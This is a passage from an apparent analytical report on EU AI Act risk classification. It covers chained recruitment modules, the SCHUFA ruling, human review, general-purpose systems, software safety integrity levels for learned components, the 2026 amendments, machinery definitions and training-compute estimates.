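The rule still depends on facts from the summariser. One applicant has a relevant degree, no certificate and four years of experience, so she scores seven points and gets an interview. If the summariser classifies a two-year job as irrelevant, she scores five points and gets no interview. Judging which experience is relevant means comparing the applicant with the job, so the summariser now does part of the ranker's work. The combination should remain high-risk for the same reason as the payslip reader and the loan rules in the previous section.

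If the company also replaced the summariser with a recruiter who types in the facts, the points rule would fall outside the Act, much as the loan rules did once a clerk typed in the income. The sorter and the scheduler would be the only AI left, and both would probably be exempt.

| Part | Alone | With the learned ranker | With a fixed rule that uses the summaries | With a fixed rule and a recruiter typing |
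|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorter | Probably exempt | Part of a high-risk system | Part of a high-risk system | Probably exempt |
| Summariser | Depends on whether it evaluates | Part of a high-risk system | Part of a high-risk system | Removed |
| Ranker or rule | Ranker high-risk; rule not AI | High-risk | Part of a high-risk system | Outside the Act |
| Scheduler | Exempt | Exempt if separable | Exempt if separable | Exempt |

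### Arguments over the whole-system rule

Without a whole-system rule, a vendor could break one high-risk product into several exempt ones. It might sell a module that extracts text, another that measures how similar two texts are, and a third that sorts a table by any column. The vendor doesn't need to mention job applicants in any of them, but a recruiter who installs all three gets a ranked list of candidates. The Commission's stated reason for the rule is to prevent this kind of evasion.

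Errors also build up along a chain. Suppose that three modules each mishandle 4% of applications, that the errors are independent, and that any one error spoils the result. About 11.5% of applications would then go wrong (1 − 0.96³). A provider that tested each module separately would find a 4% error rate each time and might never calculate the combined rate.

*Draft EU guidelines could classify more AI systems as high-risk, industry warns* (Borak, 2026) reports that business groups argue the draft guidelines leave legal uncertainties and could bring too many systems, including general-purpose AI, into the high-risk tier. This complaint is weaker for modules that come before the decision in a chain. Text-recognition software that reads scanned CVs can still keep someone from getting an interview if it misreads a date, so it makes sense to test it together with the ranker that uses its output.

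The complaint is stronger for modules that come after the decision or have nothing to do with it. A scheduler or a feature that translates the recruiter's menus adds almost no risk for applicants. But a provider that can't show such a module is separable may have to document it, test it and control changes to it along with the rest of the system. This is over-classification on a small scale, and it could discourage companies from adding useful features to high-risk products.

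The classification then depends on what "genuinely separable" means, which the Commission does not define. The test could be whether the rest of the product runs without the module, whether customers can buy the module on its own, or whether the module's output reaches the decision. These tests can give different answers for the same module. Text-recognition software is easy to remove and to sell separately, but its output reaches the decision. A scheduler may be built deeply into the product but have no effect on who gets an interview.

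To be exempt under paragraph 76, a component must be separable and must not influence the individual case. A provider might therefore be able to exempt a scheduler by selling it as a separate product, even though nothing would change for applicants. A test based on the flow of data would fit the Commission's aims better. It would keep the disguised ranking product in the high-risk tier, because each of its modules affects the final list, and it would exempt the scheduler however the company packaged it.

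Such a test would still leave a problem when the customer builds the chain. If an employer buys four modules from four vendors and connects them itself, perhaps none of the vendors intended the combination. The employer might then have to take on a provider's duties under Article 25, which covers later changes of purpose.

### When an upstream score is the decision

The SCHUFA case, mentioned in the previous section, involved a similar chain split between two companies, a credit agency and a lender. After the lender refused a loan to an applicant, whom the Court called OQ, OQ asked SCHUFA for information about the score. SCHUFA explained its method in general terms but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

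That argument could have left the applicant without the protection of Article 22 of the GDPR, because SCHUFA said its automated processing made no decision, and the lender, which did make one, could say that an employee had been involved.

In its judgment of 7 December 2023 (case C-634/21), the EU Court of Justice treated a credit score as a decision where a lender "draws strongly" on it. The Court reasoned that a narrower reading would leave a gap in people's protection, because the credit agency would have no duty to explain a score that did not count as its decision, and the lender would often not know enough about the score to explain it.

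Like the SCHUFA judgment, the Commission's whole-system rule takes into account a step's effect on what happens next, even if the step is labelled "preparatory". A firm that scores job applicants for employers could be in SCHUFA's position if employers routinely follow its scores. However, the judgment interprets the GDPR and does not establish what "materially influence" means in the AI Act.

The two tests also differ in that SCHUFA depends on how lenders use the score, while the tier under Annex III depends on what the provider intended before anyone used the system. A vendor could honestly describe its output as background information and then discover that customers follow it almost every time. The output might then count as a decision under the GDPR, while the vendor's documents still described the system as preparatory under the AI Act.

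The judgment doesn't specify how much reliance is enough. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to the refusal of a consumer loan. A ranking that an employer follows 60% of the time would be much harder to classify, particularly if the employer might have chosen many of the same people without it.

### Why a human reviewer does not lower the tier

Under paragraph 70 of the draft, a provider cannot avoid the high-risk tier by having a person approve every result. The European Commission reasons that a reviewer does not change what the system is for, so a system that ranks applicants is still for selecting them. The Act also requires human oversight of high-risk systems. If providing it were enough to leave the tier, a provider could escape all the other duties by complying with that one.

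Under paragraph 71, a person's role can still be evidence of what the system does. If a recruiter reads every CV and the software only puts the dates into a standard format, the recruiter's work helps show that the software's task is procedural. But adding an approval button to a ranking system doesn't change its task. The provider still has to prove that one of the four filter conditions applies.

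This approach reflects how little a reviewer may see. If a ranker reduces 500 applications to a shortlist of 25, a recruiter could read every shortlisted CV carefully and still miss that the best candidate was among the other 475. One of the Commission's examples is a tool that gives job applicants a risk score after a background check. A caseworker formally reviews the files, but employers may exclude people with high scores before that review.

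The drawback of the Commission's approach is that a well-supervised system gets the same label as a badly supervised one. An employer whose staff read all 500 applications before looking at the scores probably exposes applicants to less risk than one whose staff read only the top 25. California's regulations on automated decisions give this difference more weight. But a provider under the AI Act must choose a tier before the sale, when it can't know how carefully each customer will review the results. The Commission's approach lets it choose without that information.

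### Systems sold for every purpose

Intended purpose is harder to establish for a general-purpose system, such as an office assistant that can draft, summarise and compare any text. A provider that never mentions recruitment could argue that recruitment is not part of the system's purpose. A provider could also call the product suitable for everything and then forbid high-risk uses in the small print.

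The European Commission tries to prevent both in paragraph 12 of the draft. It says authorities should treat high-risk uses as part of a system's intended purpose if the provider presents the system as broadly useful and does not consistently limit or exclude those uses. This applies especially when the uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given what the system can do. The relevant documents include contracts, usage policies, terms of service, instructions and advertising.

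An office assistant advertised "for every task in your company", with no restrictions, would be high-risk because screening job applicants is one of those tasks. Banning its use for recruitment in the terms of service would not change this if the provider's website still featured a customer who used it to screen CVs, because the Commission considers an exclusion alone insufficient when the provider's other materials promote the excluded use. To stay out of the high-risk tier, the provider would have to state the limits clearly, concretely and consistently in all its materials.

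Classifying by intended use makes a system's tier depend partly on how its provider presents it. Two identical assistants can be in different tiers because one company describes its product's uses cautiously and the other markets its product more ambitiously. Marketing does affect risk, even if this difference may seem arbitrary. Customers are more likely to use a product to screen applicants if its provider has shown them how.

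A harder case is a provider that excludes all high-risk uses in every document and promotes none, but knows from its usage data that many customers screen CVs anyway. The wording of paragraph 12 seems to favour this provider, because the provider's exclusions are consistent. An authority could argue that a provider that knows about a use and keeps earning money from it "effectively provides for" that use. The Commission doesn't say whether the provider must also block the use technically, for example by making the assistant refuse to rank applicants.

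The Commission is more lenient towards specialised products. Software for evaluating tenders is not high-risk merely because someone could use it to assess a self-employed person's offer, as long as it does not in practice select or exclude the person instead of the proposal. Being capable of a high-risk use therefore isn't enough alone to change a system's intended purpose. General-purpose systems differ because their providers also claim that they are suitable for a wide range of work.

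### Can providers foresee how people will use their systems?

One objection to paragraph 12 is that it mixes intended purpose with foreseeable misuse, which the Act keeps separate. Intended purpose is what the provider wants people to do with a system, while foreseeable misuse is what it expects some people to do against its wishes. If a use becomes part of the purpose because it is foreseeable, the distinction could disappear.

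The objection has some force when a provider hasn't mentioned a use, but much less when it has advertised the system for everything. Inviting customers to use software for any task is itself a statement about its purpose, so it is reasonable to ask which tasks they will think of. The provider only has to compare its system with the list in Annex III, not predict every possible use, and a company that sells a text assistant to businesses should expect someone to use it to screen CVs.

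Preparing for all these uses is much harder than foreseeing them. The high-risk requirements depend on the intended purpose, so a provider cannot meet them once for all uses. To assess an office assistant for recruitment, the provider would need to test whether it treats groups of applicants differently. Exam marking would require marked scripts, and asylum cases would require an understanding of how mistakes affect people who may be in danger. Few companies could do this work for every use in Annex III, and most would have no commercial reason to try.

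Most providers will probably exclude high-risk uses more carefully. This would have some value, because customers would know that nobody had tested the system for those uses. An employer that used it for them anyway could take on the provider's duties, despite knowing far less about the system than the company that built it. Paragraph 12 may therefore lead to better warnings and clearer responsibility, but not to many general-purpose systems that meet the high-risk requirements.

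EU legislators debated this before passing the Act. In December 2022 the member states proposed exempting providers of general-purpose systems from the high-risk requirements if they excluded all high-risk uses in good faith. The exemption would not apply if the provider had sufficient reason to think that people might misuse the system. *Regulating ChatGPT and other Large Generative AI Models* (Hacker, Engel and Mauer, 2023) argued that regulation should focus on concrete high-risk applications rather than the pre-trained model. The final Act dropped the member states' provision and created separate duties for general-purpose models. Paragraph 12 of the draft guidelines would restore part of the earlier idea by interpretation, although it focuses on how the provider presents the system.

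AI agents are hard to classify by intended use because they have many uses and can chain steps together. One user might ask a general-purpose agent to plan a conference, and a manager might ask the same agent to fill a vacancy. To fill the vacancy, the agent could write the advert, search for candidates, compare their CVs, choose five and arrange the interviews. No engineer designed that sequence as a recruitment product, and it did not exist when the provider had to classify the agent.

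Classification under the draft would start with the provider's description of the agent. If the provider sold it for any office task without consistent limits, recruitment would be part of the intended purpose. The whole-system rule would then cover every linked step from the search to the choice of five candidates, even steps that would be exempt in a separate tool. If the provider had clearly and consistently excluded recruitment, the manager's employer might be responsible for the new use instead. The tier would then change when the manager typed the instruction, possibly without anyone at either company noticing.

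The Commission has not yet explained how to handle that situation. It is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25. Uuk reported that the Act's Advisory Forum, which brings together commercial and non-commercial representatives, met on 16 November 2026 and discussed AI agents as a possible subject for its future work.

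## Software safety classes when one component is learned

The tier of a system on the Annex III list depends on what the provider intends it to do. Engineers who build brakes, infusion pumps and flight controls have long sorted software instead by the harm its failure could cause. Their standards do this with integrity levels, and the AI Act's product route uses a simpler form of the same idea for safety components. Learned components are a problem for the standards in particular, because engineers designed the strictest checks for software that people write line by line.

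### How software gets its integrity level

IEC 61508, whose second edition dates from 2010, is the general standard for electronic safety systems. Several industries have their own versions, and *AI at work* (2021) lists those for machinery (IEC 62061) and process plants (IEC 61511). Engineers start from a hazard and calculate how much a protective function must reduce the risk. Suppose an unprotected press would injure someone once every ten years, and the tolerable rate is one injury in 5,000 years. The protection may then fail no more than once in every 500 times it has to act, which puts it in the second of four safety integrity levels (SILs).

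| Level | Average chance of failure on each demand |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 |

These bands apply to protection that has to act no more than once a year. For protection that has to act more often, the standard uses dangerous failures per hour.

ISO 26262 (second edition, 2018) covers road vehicles. Engineers rate each hazardous event for severity (up to 3), how often the vehicle is in the relevant situation (up to 4), and how hard it would be for people to avoid the harm (up to 3). They can add the ratings to quickly find the Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL. A total of ten gives ASIL D, the strictest, and seven gives ASIL A. Full braking for no reason on a motorway could score ten. If drivers behind could usually steer clear, it would score nine, which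 is ASIL C.

*An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) explains that a safety goal, such as avoiding unintended braking, has an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which the requirements derived from that goal inherit. For each ASIL, the standard grades development methods as highly recommended, recommended or neither. Elements rated QM, for "quality management", need no special safety management.

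In aviation, DO-178C (2011) assigns software to levels from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where a failure would not affect safety. It sets 71 objectives for level A and 26 for level D. A separate assessment of the aircraft determines the level, so missing a hazard in that assessment can put the software at the wrong level, as happened with the Boeing 737 MAX.

IEC 62304 (2006, amended in 2015) sorts medical software into three classes. The top one, class C, is for software that could contribute to death or serious injury. Engineers must assume the software will fail. They can lower the class by adding protection outside the software, such as a mechanical valve that limits the flow of a drug, but not by arguing that a bug is unlikely.

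The US military's MIL-STD-882E (2012, updated in 2023) also accounts for how much control the software has. Engineers combine one of five control categories with the severity of the possible harm to get an index, and software with an index of 1 needs the most work.

| Control category | What the software does | Index if the harm could be catastrophic | Index if it could only be marginal |
|---|---|---|---|
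| Autonomous | Controls hazardous hardware with no chance of intervention | 1 | 3 |
| Semi-autonomous | Controls it, but leaves time for a person or separate safeguard to intervene | 1 | 3 |
| Redundant fault-tolerant | Issues commands, with independent safeguards against each hazard | 2 | 4 |
| Influential | Supplies information that people may use in decisions | 3 | 4 |
| No safety impact | Has no control over hazards and supplies no safety information | 5 | 5 |

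At index 1, engineers must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code and carry out in-depth safety testing, while index 4 requires only safety testing. A detector that starts out assisting an operator and later stops the machine by itself could move from index 3 to index 1 without any change to the detection code.

Under the European Commission's draft, having a human reviewer doesn't lower a system's tier for Annex III. The military standard does give credit for human oversight, but the credit depends on what a person or safeguard can physically prevent. An operator with half a second to react would count for very little.

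The committees responsible for IEC 61508, ISO 26262 and IEC 62304 have all begun work on new editions.

### What a learned component lacks

Engineers can measure how fast hardware wears out, but a software mistake is present from the start and causes a failure whenever an input triggers it. The standards therefore control software mistakes mainly through the development process, which depends on evidence that is hard to produce for learned components.

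An engineer can specify that a robot must lose power within 200 milliseconds if its gate opens while the arm is moving, but nobody can write an equally complete description of how people look to a camera when they are crouching, carrying boxes or standing half behind a pallet. That is the main reason to use machine learning to detect them. The training images partly replace a specification, but nobody has a list of the situations they leave out.

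Under DO-178C, engineers must also trace each requirement to the code that implements it, and the code back to a requirement, so that a reviewer can spot a forgotten requirement or code with no purpose. A neural network has millions of weights, and none of them corresponds to a requirement such as "detect crouching people". A developer can link that requirement to training images and a test score, which is useful, but a reviewer still can't see from these what else the network has learned to do.

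Code coverage, the share of a program that tests have exercised, is a poor measure of how well a neural network has been tested. At level A, DO-178C requires tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself. For the rule "stop if the gate is open and the arm is moving", three tests are enough, one with both conditions true and one with each condition false in turn. A neural network mostly runs the same multiplications and additions on every image, so a single photograph of an empty room could exercise nearly every line of its code, even if nobody had tested the detector on a person.

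Statistical testing can fill part of the gap. If a detector has no misses in about 300 independent trials, its developer can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1 in 100 people under those conditions. To support a claim of 1 in 10,000, the developer would need about 30,000 trials without a miss. The trials must also resemble real use and be independent of one another. For example, 300 frames of one worker in one video are closer to a single trial than to 300. Testing is therefore a plausible basis for modest claims, but the upper integrity levels require many more trials.

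These problems are worse for some learned components than for others, depending on whether people can inspect and test the finished function. For example, a logistic regression with four weights, like the credit scorecard discussed earlier, fits on one line, and an engineer can work out its output for any input.

### Separating parts and splitting requirements

In a hybrid system, the learned part's weaknesses may affect everything around it. Under these standards, software with parts at different levels generally takes the highest level, unless engineers show that the lower-level parts cannot interfere with the others. For example, if a music recommender shares a processor with the brake software, the recommender has to meet the brakes' standard unless engineers show that it cannot interfere with them. It could interfere by overwriting memory, using up processor time or sending bad messages.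 Engineers prevent this with protected memory, reserved time slots and message checks, or by using two computers.

For Annex III, the Commission's draft has a similar exception for functions that are "genuinely separable", but it does not define the term. The safety standards are much more specific about the evidence. They also give companies a strong incentive to keep large learned components separate, since developing one to ASIL D by conventional methods is probably infeasible.

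ISO 26262 allows engineers to split one requirement between two parts. An ASIL D requirement can become two ASIL B requirements, a C and an A, or a D and a QM. Each part must be able to satisfy the original requirement without the other. Engineers write the original level in brackets, so "B(D)" means a B requirement that came from a D. They must still integrate and test the combined parts at level D, and the targets for random hardware failures do not change.

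The split into D and QM looks ideal for hybrid systems, because a deterministic part can meet ASIL D while the learned part only has to meet QM. For example, an emergency braking system must not brake hard unnecessarily. A learned detector requests braking, and a hand-written limiter cuts the force after a moment unless the radar also detects an obstacle. If the limiter meets ASIL D and can prevent dangerous unintended braking by itself, mistaken requests from the detector matter much less.

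The opposite error is harder to handle, because if the detector misses a pedestrian, the limiter has nothing to limit. To take over that requirement, the deterministic part would have to find pedestrians by itself, and if engineers could write reliable rules for this, they wouldn't need the network. Splitting therefore helps most when there is a simple safe action that doesn't depend on understanding the scene.

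Two parts are separate enough to coexist if a failure in one can't cause a failure in the other. To be independent, they must also have no common cause of failure, such as a shared power supply or the same misunderstanding of what the customer wanted.

Independence between two pieces of software is hard to achieve. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran a million test cases on each of 27 programs that students at two universities had written independently to the same specification. Several programs failed on the same case much more often than chance would predict. Two neural networks trained on overlapping sets of street scenes could easily have the same problem. A company that splits a D requirement into a B requirement for each of two such networks would need good evidence that they don't both miss the same unusual pedestrians.

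### A robot cell in numbers

When two safeguards protect against the same hazard, the risk depends heavily on whether they fail independently. Suppose a robot works in a fenced cell that people enter less than once a year while it is running. A camera with a learned detector tells the robot to stop when it sees someone. A deterministic circuit with its own switch on the gate also cuts the power. The detector misses 1 in 100 demands, and the circuit fails on 5 in 1,000. A person is in danger only if both fail.

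If the failures are independent, the chance of both is:

0.01 × 0.005 = 0.00005, or 5 in 100,000

Now suppose that 10% of the stop circuit's failures share a cause with the detector's, such as a voltage drop that disables both. In those cases the detector offers no protection. In the other 90% it still misses about 1 in 100:

(0.1 × 0.005) + (0.9 × 0.005 × 0.01) = 0.000545, or about 5.5 in 10,000

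The result is about eleven times worse and falls one IEC 61508 band lower. Even a much smaller overlap would take the pair out of the best band, which happens once about 1% of the stop circuit's failures have a shared cause. An annex to IEC 61508 has a scoring method for estimating such overlaps between redundant channels, and its basic results for sensors range from 1% to 10%.

The wiring can matter even more. If the stop circuit has no gate switch and waits for a signal from the detector, the robot keeps moving when either the circuit or the detector fails. The chance of that is 1 − (0.99 × 0.995), or about 1.5 in 100, which is higher than for a stop circuit with its own switch and no camera.

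| Arrangement | Chance that the robot doesn't stop | Matching band |
|---|---|---|
| Stop circuit with its own switch, no detector | 5 in 1,000 | SIL 2 |
| Both, independent | 5 in 100,000 | SIL 4 |
| Both, with 10% of the circuit's failures shared | About 5.5 in 10,000 | SIL 3 |
| Circuit that relies on the detector's signal | About 1.5 in 100 | SIL 1 |

The detector's average miss rate can also hide a group of people it nearly always misses. Suppose 1% of entries are by a technician who crawls under the conveyor, and the detector misses her every time but nobody else. Its overall miss rate is still 1 in 100. But the chance that the robot fails to stop for her is 5 in 1,000, a hundred times the figure for the independent pair.

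These numbers alone would not be enough to give the cell an integrity level. IEC 61508 also requires a suitable development process, limits the level that can be claimed for certain hardware designs, and expects evidence of protection against systematic mistakes. The detector has a test score but little of that other evidence. A cautious manufacturer would probably develop the stop circuit to the full level that the hazard requires, without counting the camera toward that level. The camera could still be useful because it might slow the robot before anyone reached the gate.

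### Sorting AI by its role and by how well engineers can check it

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have tried to adapt this approach to AI. Their *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), usually known as TR 5469, covers AI inside safety functions, conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment, and AI that helps engineers develop safety functions. One of the two ways it sorts AI is by usage level, which describes the AI's connection to safety.

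| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example in the robot cell |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can make its decisions | The detector that triggers the stop |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but cannot make its decisions | A diagnostic tool that reports a dirty lens |
| B1 | Used only in development, where the resulting function can make decisions automatically | A tool that writes the stop circuit's code |
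| B2 | Used only in development, with no such automated decisions | A tool that suggests extra test cases |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | A planner that chooses the arm's path |
| D | Outside it, and separate enough to have no effect | A parts counter on another computer |

Level C covers a risk that is easy to overlook. The path planner has no safety job, but a bad plan could send the arm towards its outer limit, where a protective stop has to catch it. If that protection fails on 5 in 1,000 demands and the planner raises the demands from one a year to twenty, the expected number of failures rises from one in 200 years to one in ten. The protection hasn't changed at all. (At twenty demands a year, engineers would also have to switch to the hourly failure bands.)

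The report also sorts technology by how well existing methods can assure it. Engineers can develop and review class I technology using existing safety standards. For class II, those standards aren't sufficient, but engineers can identify further methods that would reduce the risk enough. For class III, no adequate set of methods is known. Small, readable models would often fit class I, while a vision network might be class II or III depending on its task and the evidence its developers can produce.

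Combining the two gives a sensible answer for most straddling systems. A class III model could be acceptable as a parts counter at level D, but there would be no recognised way to justify it as the detector at level A1. The border between classes II and III is a matter of judgement and moves with research. A better verification method could change a network's class even if the network stayed the same. *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (2025) listed ISO and IEC's own specification on verifying and validating AI systems as still under development.

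A technical report also contains no requirements, so TR 5469 classifies systems without attaching duties to the classes. Its successor, the three-part TS 22440, is meant to add requirements. *Artificial intelligence*, an entry in the catalogue of the German standards body DIN, lists Part 1 as a project and describes it as requirements for use with existing safety standards. Part 2 contains guidance, according to the *New Work Item Proposal* published by the British standards body BSI. ISO/IEC registered Part 3, which contains examples of application, in May 2024. Carmakers have a separate document, ISO/PAS 8800 (ISO, 2024), which includes a clause on applying ISO 26262 to AI systems.

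Aviation has gone furthest towards binding rules. In November 2025 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) opened a consultation on its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. EASA sorts applications by how people and AI share the work. At level 1 the AI assists a person, at level 2 they work as a team, and level 3 is more advanced automation. The proposal covers levels 1 and 2 for supervised and unsupervised machine learning. It uses "learning assurance", which adds checks on the training data and the learning process to the usual checks on software.

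In its 2024 concept paper, EASA expected to limit applications in which learned parts had the most critical assurance levels, and it advised against lowering the level of items inside a learned part. This is stricter than the splitting that ISO 26262 allows for cars. The caution seems reasonable while there is so little evidence on how often learned parts fail together, but it may also rule out designs in which a good deterministic monitor would keep passengers safe.

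The European Commission must also take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account in aviation law. The 2026 amendments extended this duty to seven more articles of the aviation regulation, a change that *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* describes as a technical correction.

### The AI Act's safety-component test

The Act has no counterpart to SIL 1 to 4. If a regulated product needs an outside assessment, the Act classifies all of its AI safety components as high-risk.

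A system can be a safety component in two ways. It may have a safety function, meaning that its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. The European Commission's draft gives the example of a vision system that detects people in a robot cell and triggers a safe stop. Or it may have some other purpose, but its failure would endanger people or property.

The Commission illustrates the second alternative with an AI system that makes a household gas appliance burn fuel more efficiently. Saving fuel isn't a safety function, but the optimiser is a safety component if the appliance is designed so that a fault in the optimiser could produce carbon monoxide, a fire or an explosion. Software that only learns a family's heating schedule is not a safety component, because its failure would mean a cold house or a higher bill.

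The test is harder to evade than the Annex III rules because it has two alternatives. A provider largely controls the intended purpose but has much less control over what happens when the product fails. The Commission would look for evidence of the effects of failure in the system's architecture and failure analysis. The draft's examples of failure go beyond crashes to include missed detections, false alarms, late responses and gradual drift, all of which are common in learned components.

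The tier in the gas example depends on the appliance's design, so a manufacturer could try to change the tier by adding protection. If the manufacturer fitted a separate sensor and a hand-written rule that shuts off the gas when carbon monoxide rises, a fault in the optimiser might only turn the heating off. The same reasoning lets engineers lower a medical device's software class with a mechanical valve, and it gives manufacturers an incentive to make the product safer.

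It is hard to decide how reliable the backup must be, because the Commission requires more than a "theoretical possibility" of danger but gives no number. Suppose the optimiser creates a dangerous mixture once in ten years and the shut-off fails on 1 in 1,000 demands. One household would then face a carbon monoxide leak about once in 10,000 years, which sounds theoretical, but a million homes with the appliance would have about 100 leaks a year. An engineer using IEC 61508 would have to compare such a figure with a target for tolerable risk, whereas a provider using the draft guidelines could cite whichever figure suited its argument.

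### What the July 2026 amendment changed

The Commission published its draft in May 2026, and legislators changed the underlying test in July. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) keeps the two alternatives and adds the Commission's reading of "safety function" to the definition. It also adds three paragraphs to Article 6 of the Act. These paragraphs apply from 2 August 2028, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation narrowing the scope of the safety component*.

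The new paragraph 1a exempts convenience and performance software, but only for non-safety aspects. Paragraph 1b removes the exemption for any system whose failure "would endanger health and safety". The result for the gas optimiser is therefore the same as before. It appears exempt under 1a because it only optimises performance, but it loses the exemption under 1b because of the carbon monoxide risk.

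Under the third addition, paragraph 1c, an outside assessment no longer counts if a product needs it only because of risks such as radio interference. A connected device therefore can't become high-risk just because an outside body has to examine its radio.

The definition of a safety component covers danger to property, but paragraph 1b mentions only health and safety, a gap that may affect real products. If a fault in the optimiser could crack the boiler and flood an empty kitchen without endangering anyone, the optimiser would be a safety component under the May draft. Under the amended text, a provider could argue that paragraph 1a exempts it and that nothing in paragraph 1b brings it back into scope. An authority could reply that a function that can destroy property is not "non-safety related". The regulation's explanation supports this reply, because it describes the aim as covering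 systems that could harm people or property. The authority probably has the better argument, but the provider's case isn't hopeless.

The wording on likelihood also differs, since the draft refers in places to failures that "could" endanger people, while paragraph 1b uses "would". A lift's door controller could hurt somebody if it misjudged an obstacle, but most misjudgements would only cause the door to bump a shoulder or a suitcase. The Commission lists the controller among its examples, so it would be odd if the change of verb excluded it, but the final guidelines will need to address the difference.

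### Two definitions for machinery

The amendment made a larger change for machines, including the robot cell. It moved the Machinery Regulation from Section A of Annex I to Section B, so the Act's requirements no longer apply to them directly. The Act still determines which AI systems in machinery are high-risk, and the Commission must add the requirements to machinery law through secondary legislation that applies by 2 August 2028.

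The European Parliament wanted to move every product law in Section A. An April 2026 note from the Council of the EU (2026), which represents the member states, recorded no support for this "radical change", and in the end only machinery moved. Manufacturers still welcomed the change. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026), from a technology industry association, estimates that a typical small firm will save up to €600,000 in its first year by avoiding a second assessment. The association complains that medical device makers, 95% of which are small or growing companies, got no such relief.

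In *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers*, published in Social Europe, the European Trade Union Confederation describes a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a worker and does not apply the emergency brake. The confederation argues that machinery will have no AI-specific safeguards until the Commission acts, and that a narrower definition of a safety component could exclude such brakes from the high-risk tier.

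The second worry doesn't fit the amended test. Emergency braking qualifies on both grounds, because it is meant to prevent injury and its failure is dangerous. The first worry is partly about timing. The Act's product rules won't apply before 2 August 2028 either, so the move creates no gap if the Commission meets its deadline. The risk is that the new requirements arrive late or turn out weaker. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by EUROGIP, a French organisation that works on occupational risks, also concludes that the effect will depend on the content of those requirements. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers may rely on those written for the AI Act. This offers little help so far, because European Parliament Research counted only one of these in October, the quality-management standard.

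The two laws also define "safety component" differently. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which applies from 20 January 2027, requires a component to meet every part of its definition.

| | AI Act, as amended | Machinery Regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Basic test | Safety function or dangerous failure | Safety function and dangerous failure |
| Sold separately? | Not necessary | Required |
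| Needed for the machine to work? | Irrelevant | Must be unnecessary, or replaceable by a normal component |
| Who or what is in danger | People or property | People |

A camera that a robot maker builds into its own cell and never sells separately is therefore a safety component under the AI Act but not under the Machinery Regulation. The same is true of software that optimises welding speed, because it has no safety function but could swing the arm into someone if it failed. Schnitzer and colleagues cite earlier research that found similar inconsistencies between the Act's terms and those in other EU laws. The Commission's draft treats the Act's definition as the only relevant one for deciding whether a system is high-risk, which at least gives providers a starting point.

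The Machinery Regulation still matters at the next step, because it determines which machines need an outside assessment. Its strictest list, as it appears in the European Commission's *Annexes to COM(2021)202* (2021), includes safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". A separate entry covers machines with such systems built in, so the robot is on the list even if its maker doesn't sell the camera separately. But both entries cover only systems that ensure safety functions. The welding optimiser has no safety function, so it would be high-risk only if its machine needed an outside assessment for some other reason. An equally dangerous optimiser in a gas appliance would be high-risk, because gas appliances always need an outside assessment.

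Manufacturers of listed machines in a less strict group may assess their own products if they follow harmonised standards that cover all the relevant safety requirements. Under the Commission's draft, choosing self-assessment doesn't remove a machine from the high-risk tier. The draft treats the mandatory use of those standards as equivalent to outside scrutiny.

The regulation's list of definitions doesn't include "self-evolving", and the classification of the robot cell's detector may depend on what the term means. If the detector keeps learning from each shift, it clearly qualifies. If the manufacturer trains it once and then freezes its weights, they could argue that nothing evolves after the sale. The detector might then need no outside assessment and fall outside the high-risk tier, even though it does the same job and misses the same people. An authority could answer that the behaviour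 evolved during training, much as the Commission places inference mainly in the building phase when it decides what counts as AI. But "self-evolving" more naturally describes a system that changes in use, and many manufacturers freeze safety-critical models because a fixed version is easier to test.

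## Training-compute thresholds and models built in several steps

Lawmakers in Europe and the United States sort general-purpose models mainly by how much compute goes into training them. They do this because such a model has no single function whose failure engineers can analyse, as they can with a robot's stop circuit.

Heim and Koessler (2024) argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* that a threshold on training compute is currently the most suitable way to identify models that deserve scrutiny, because training compute correlates with capabilities and risks and developers can quantify it. Developers know the rough figure early because they have to reserve chips before they train a large model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add that training compute combines model size and the amount of training data in one number,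 so the law needs only one cut-off. The Commission still calls compute "an imperfect proxy" for what a model can do.

### Estimating the number of operations

For many language models, a developer can estimate training compute with one multiplication:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words or pieces of words in its training data. For each token, training takes about six operations per parameter, two to make a prediction and four to work out how the parameter should change. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens needs about 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

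The other method calculates compute from the hardware used. The developer multiplies the number of chips by the training time in seconds, the chips' top speed and the share of that speed they reach. An Nvidia H100, a common chip for training AI, can perform about 989 trillion operations a second. At half that speed, 5,000 of them would perform 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations in about 30 days.

The formula can mislead when a model uses only some of its parameters at a time. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion for each token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. With 37 billion parameters, the formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which matches DeepSeek's own figure. With all 671 billion, it gives 6.0 × 10²⁵, which is above the AI Act's cut-off for systemic risk. The Commission limits the formula to "dense" models, which use all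 their parameters for every token. The *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, published by the Commission's research centre, discusses how hard it is to estimate compute for complex designs and calls for standard methods.

The Commission accepts an error of up to 30%, so a provider that reports 8 × 10²⁴ operations in good faith may have used 1.04 × 10²⁵.

Providers also have to decide which operations to include. The general rule is to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, but the Commission makes several exceptions.

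| Counts towards the 10²⁵ cut-off | Need not count |
|---|---|
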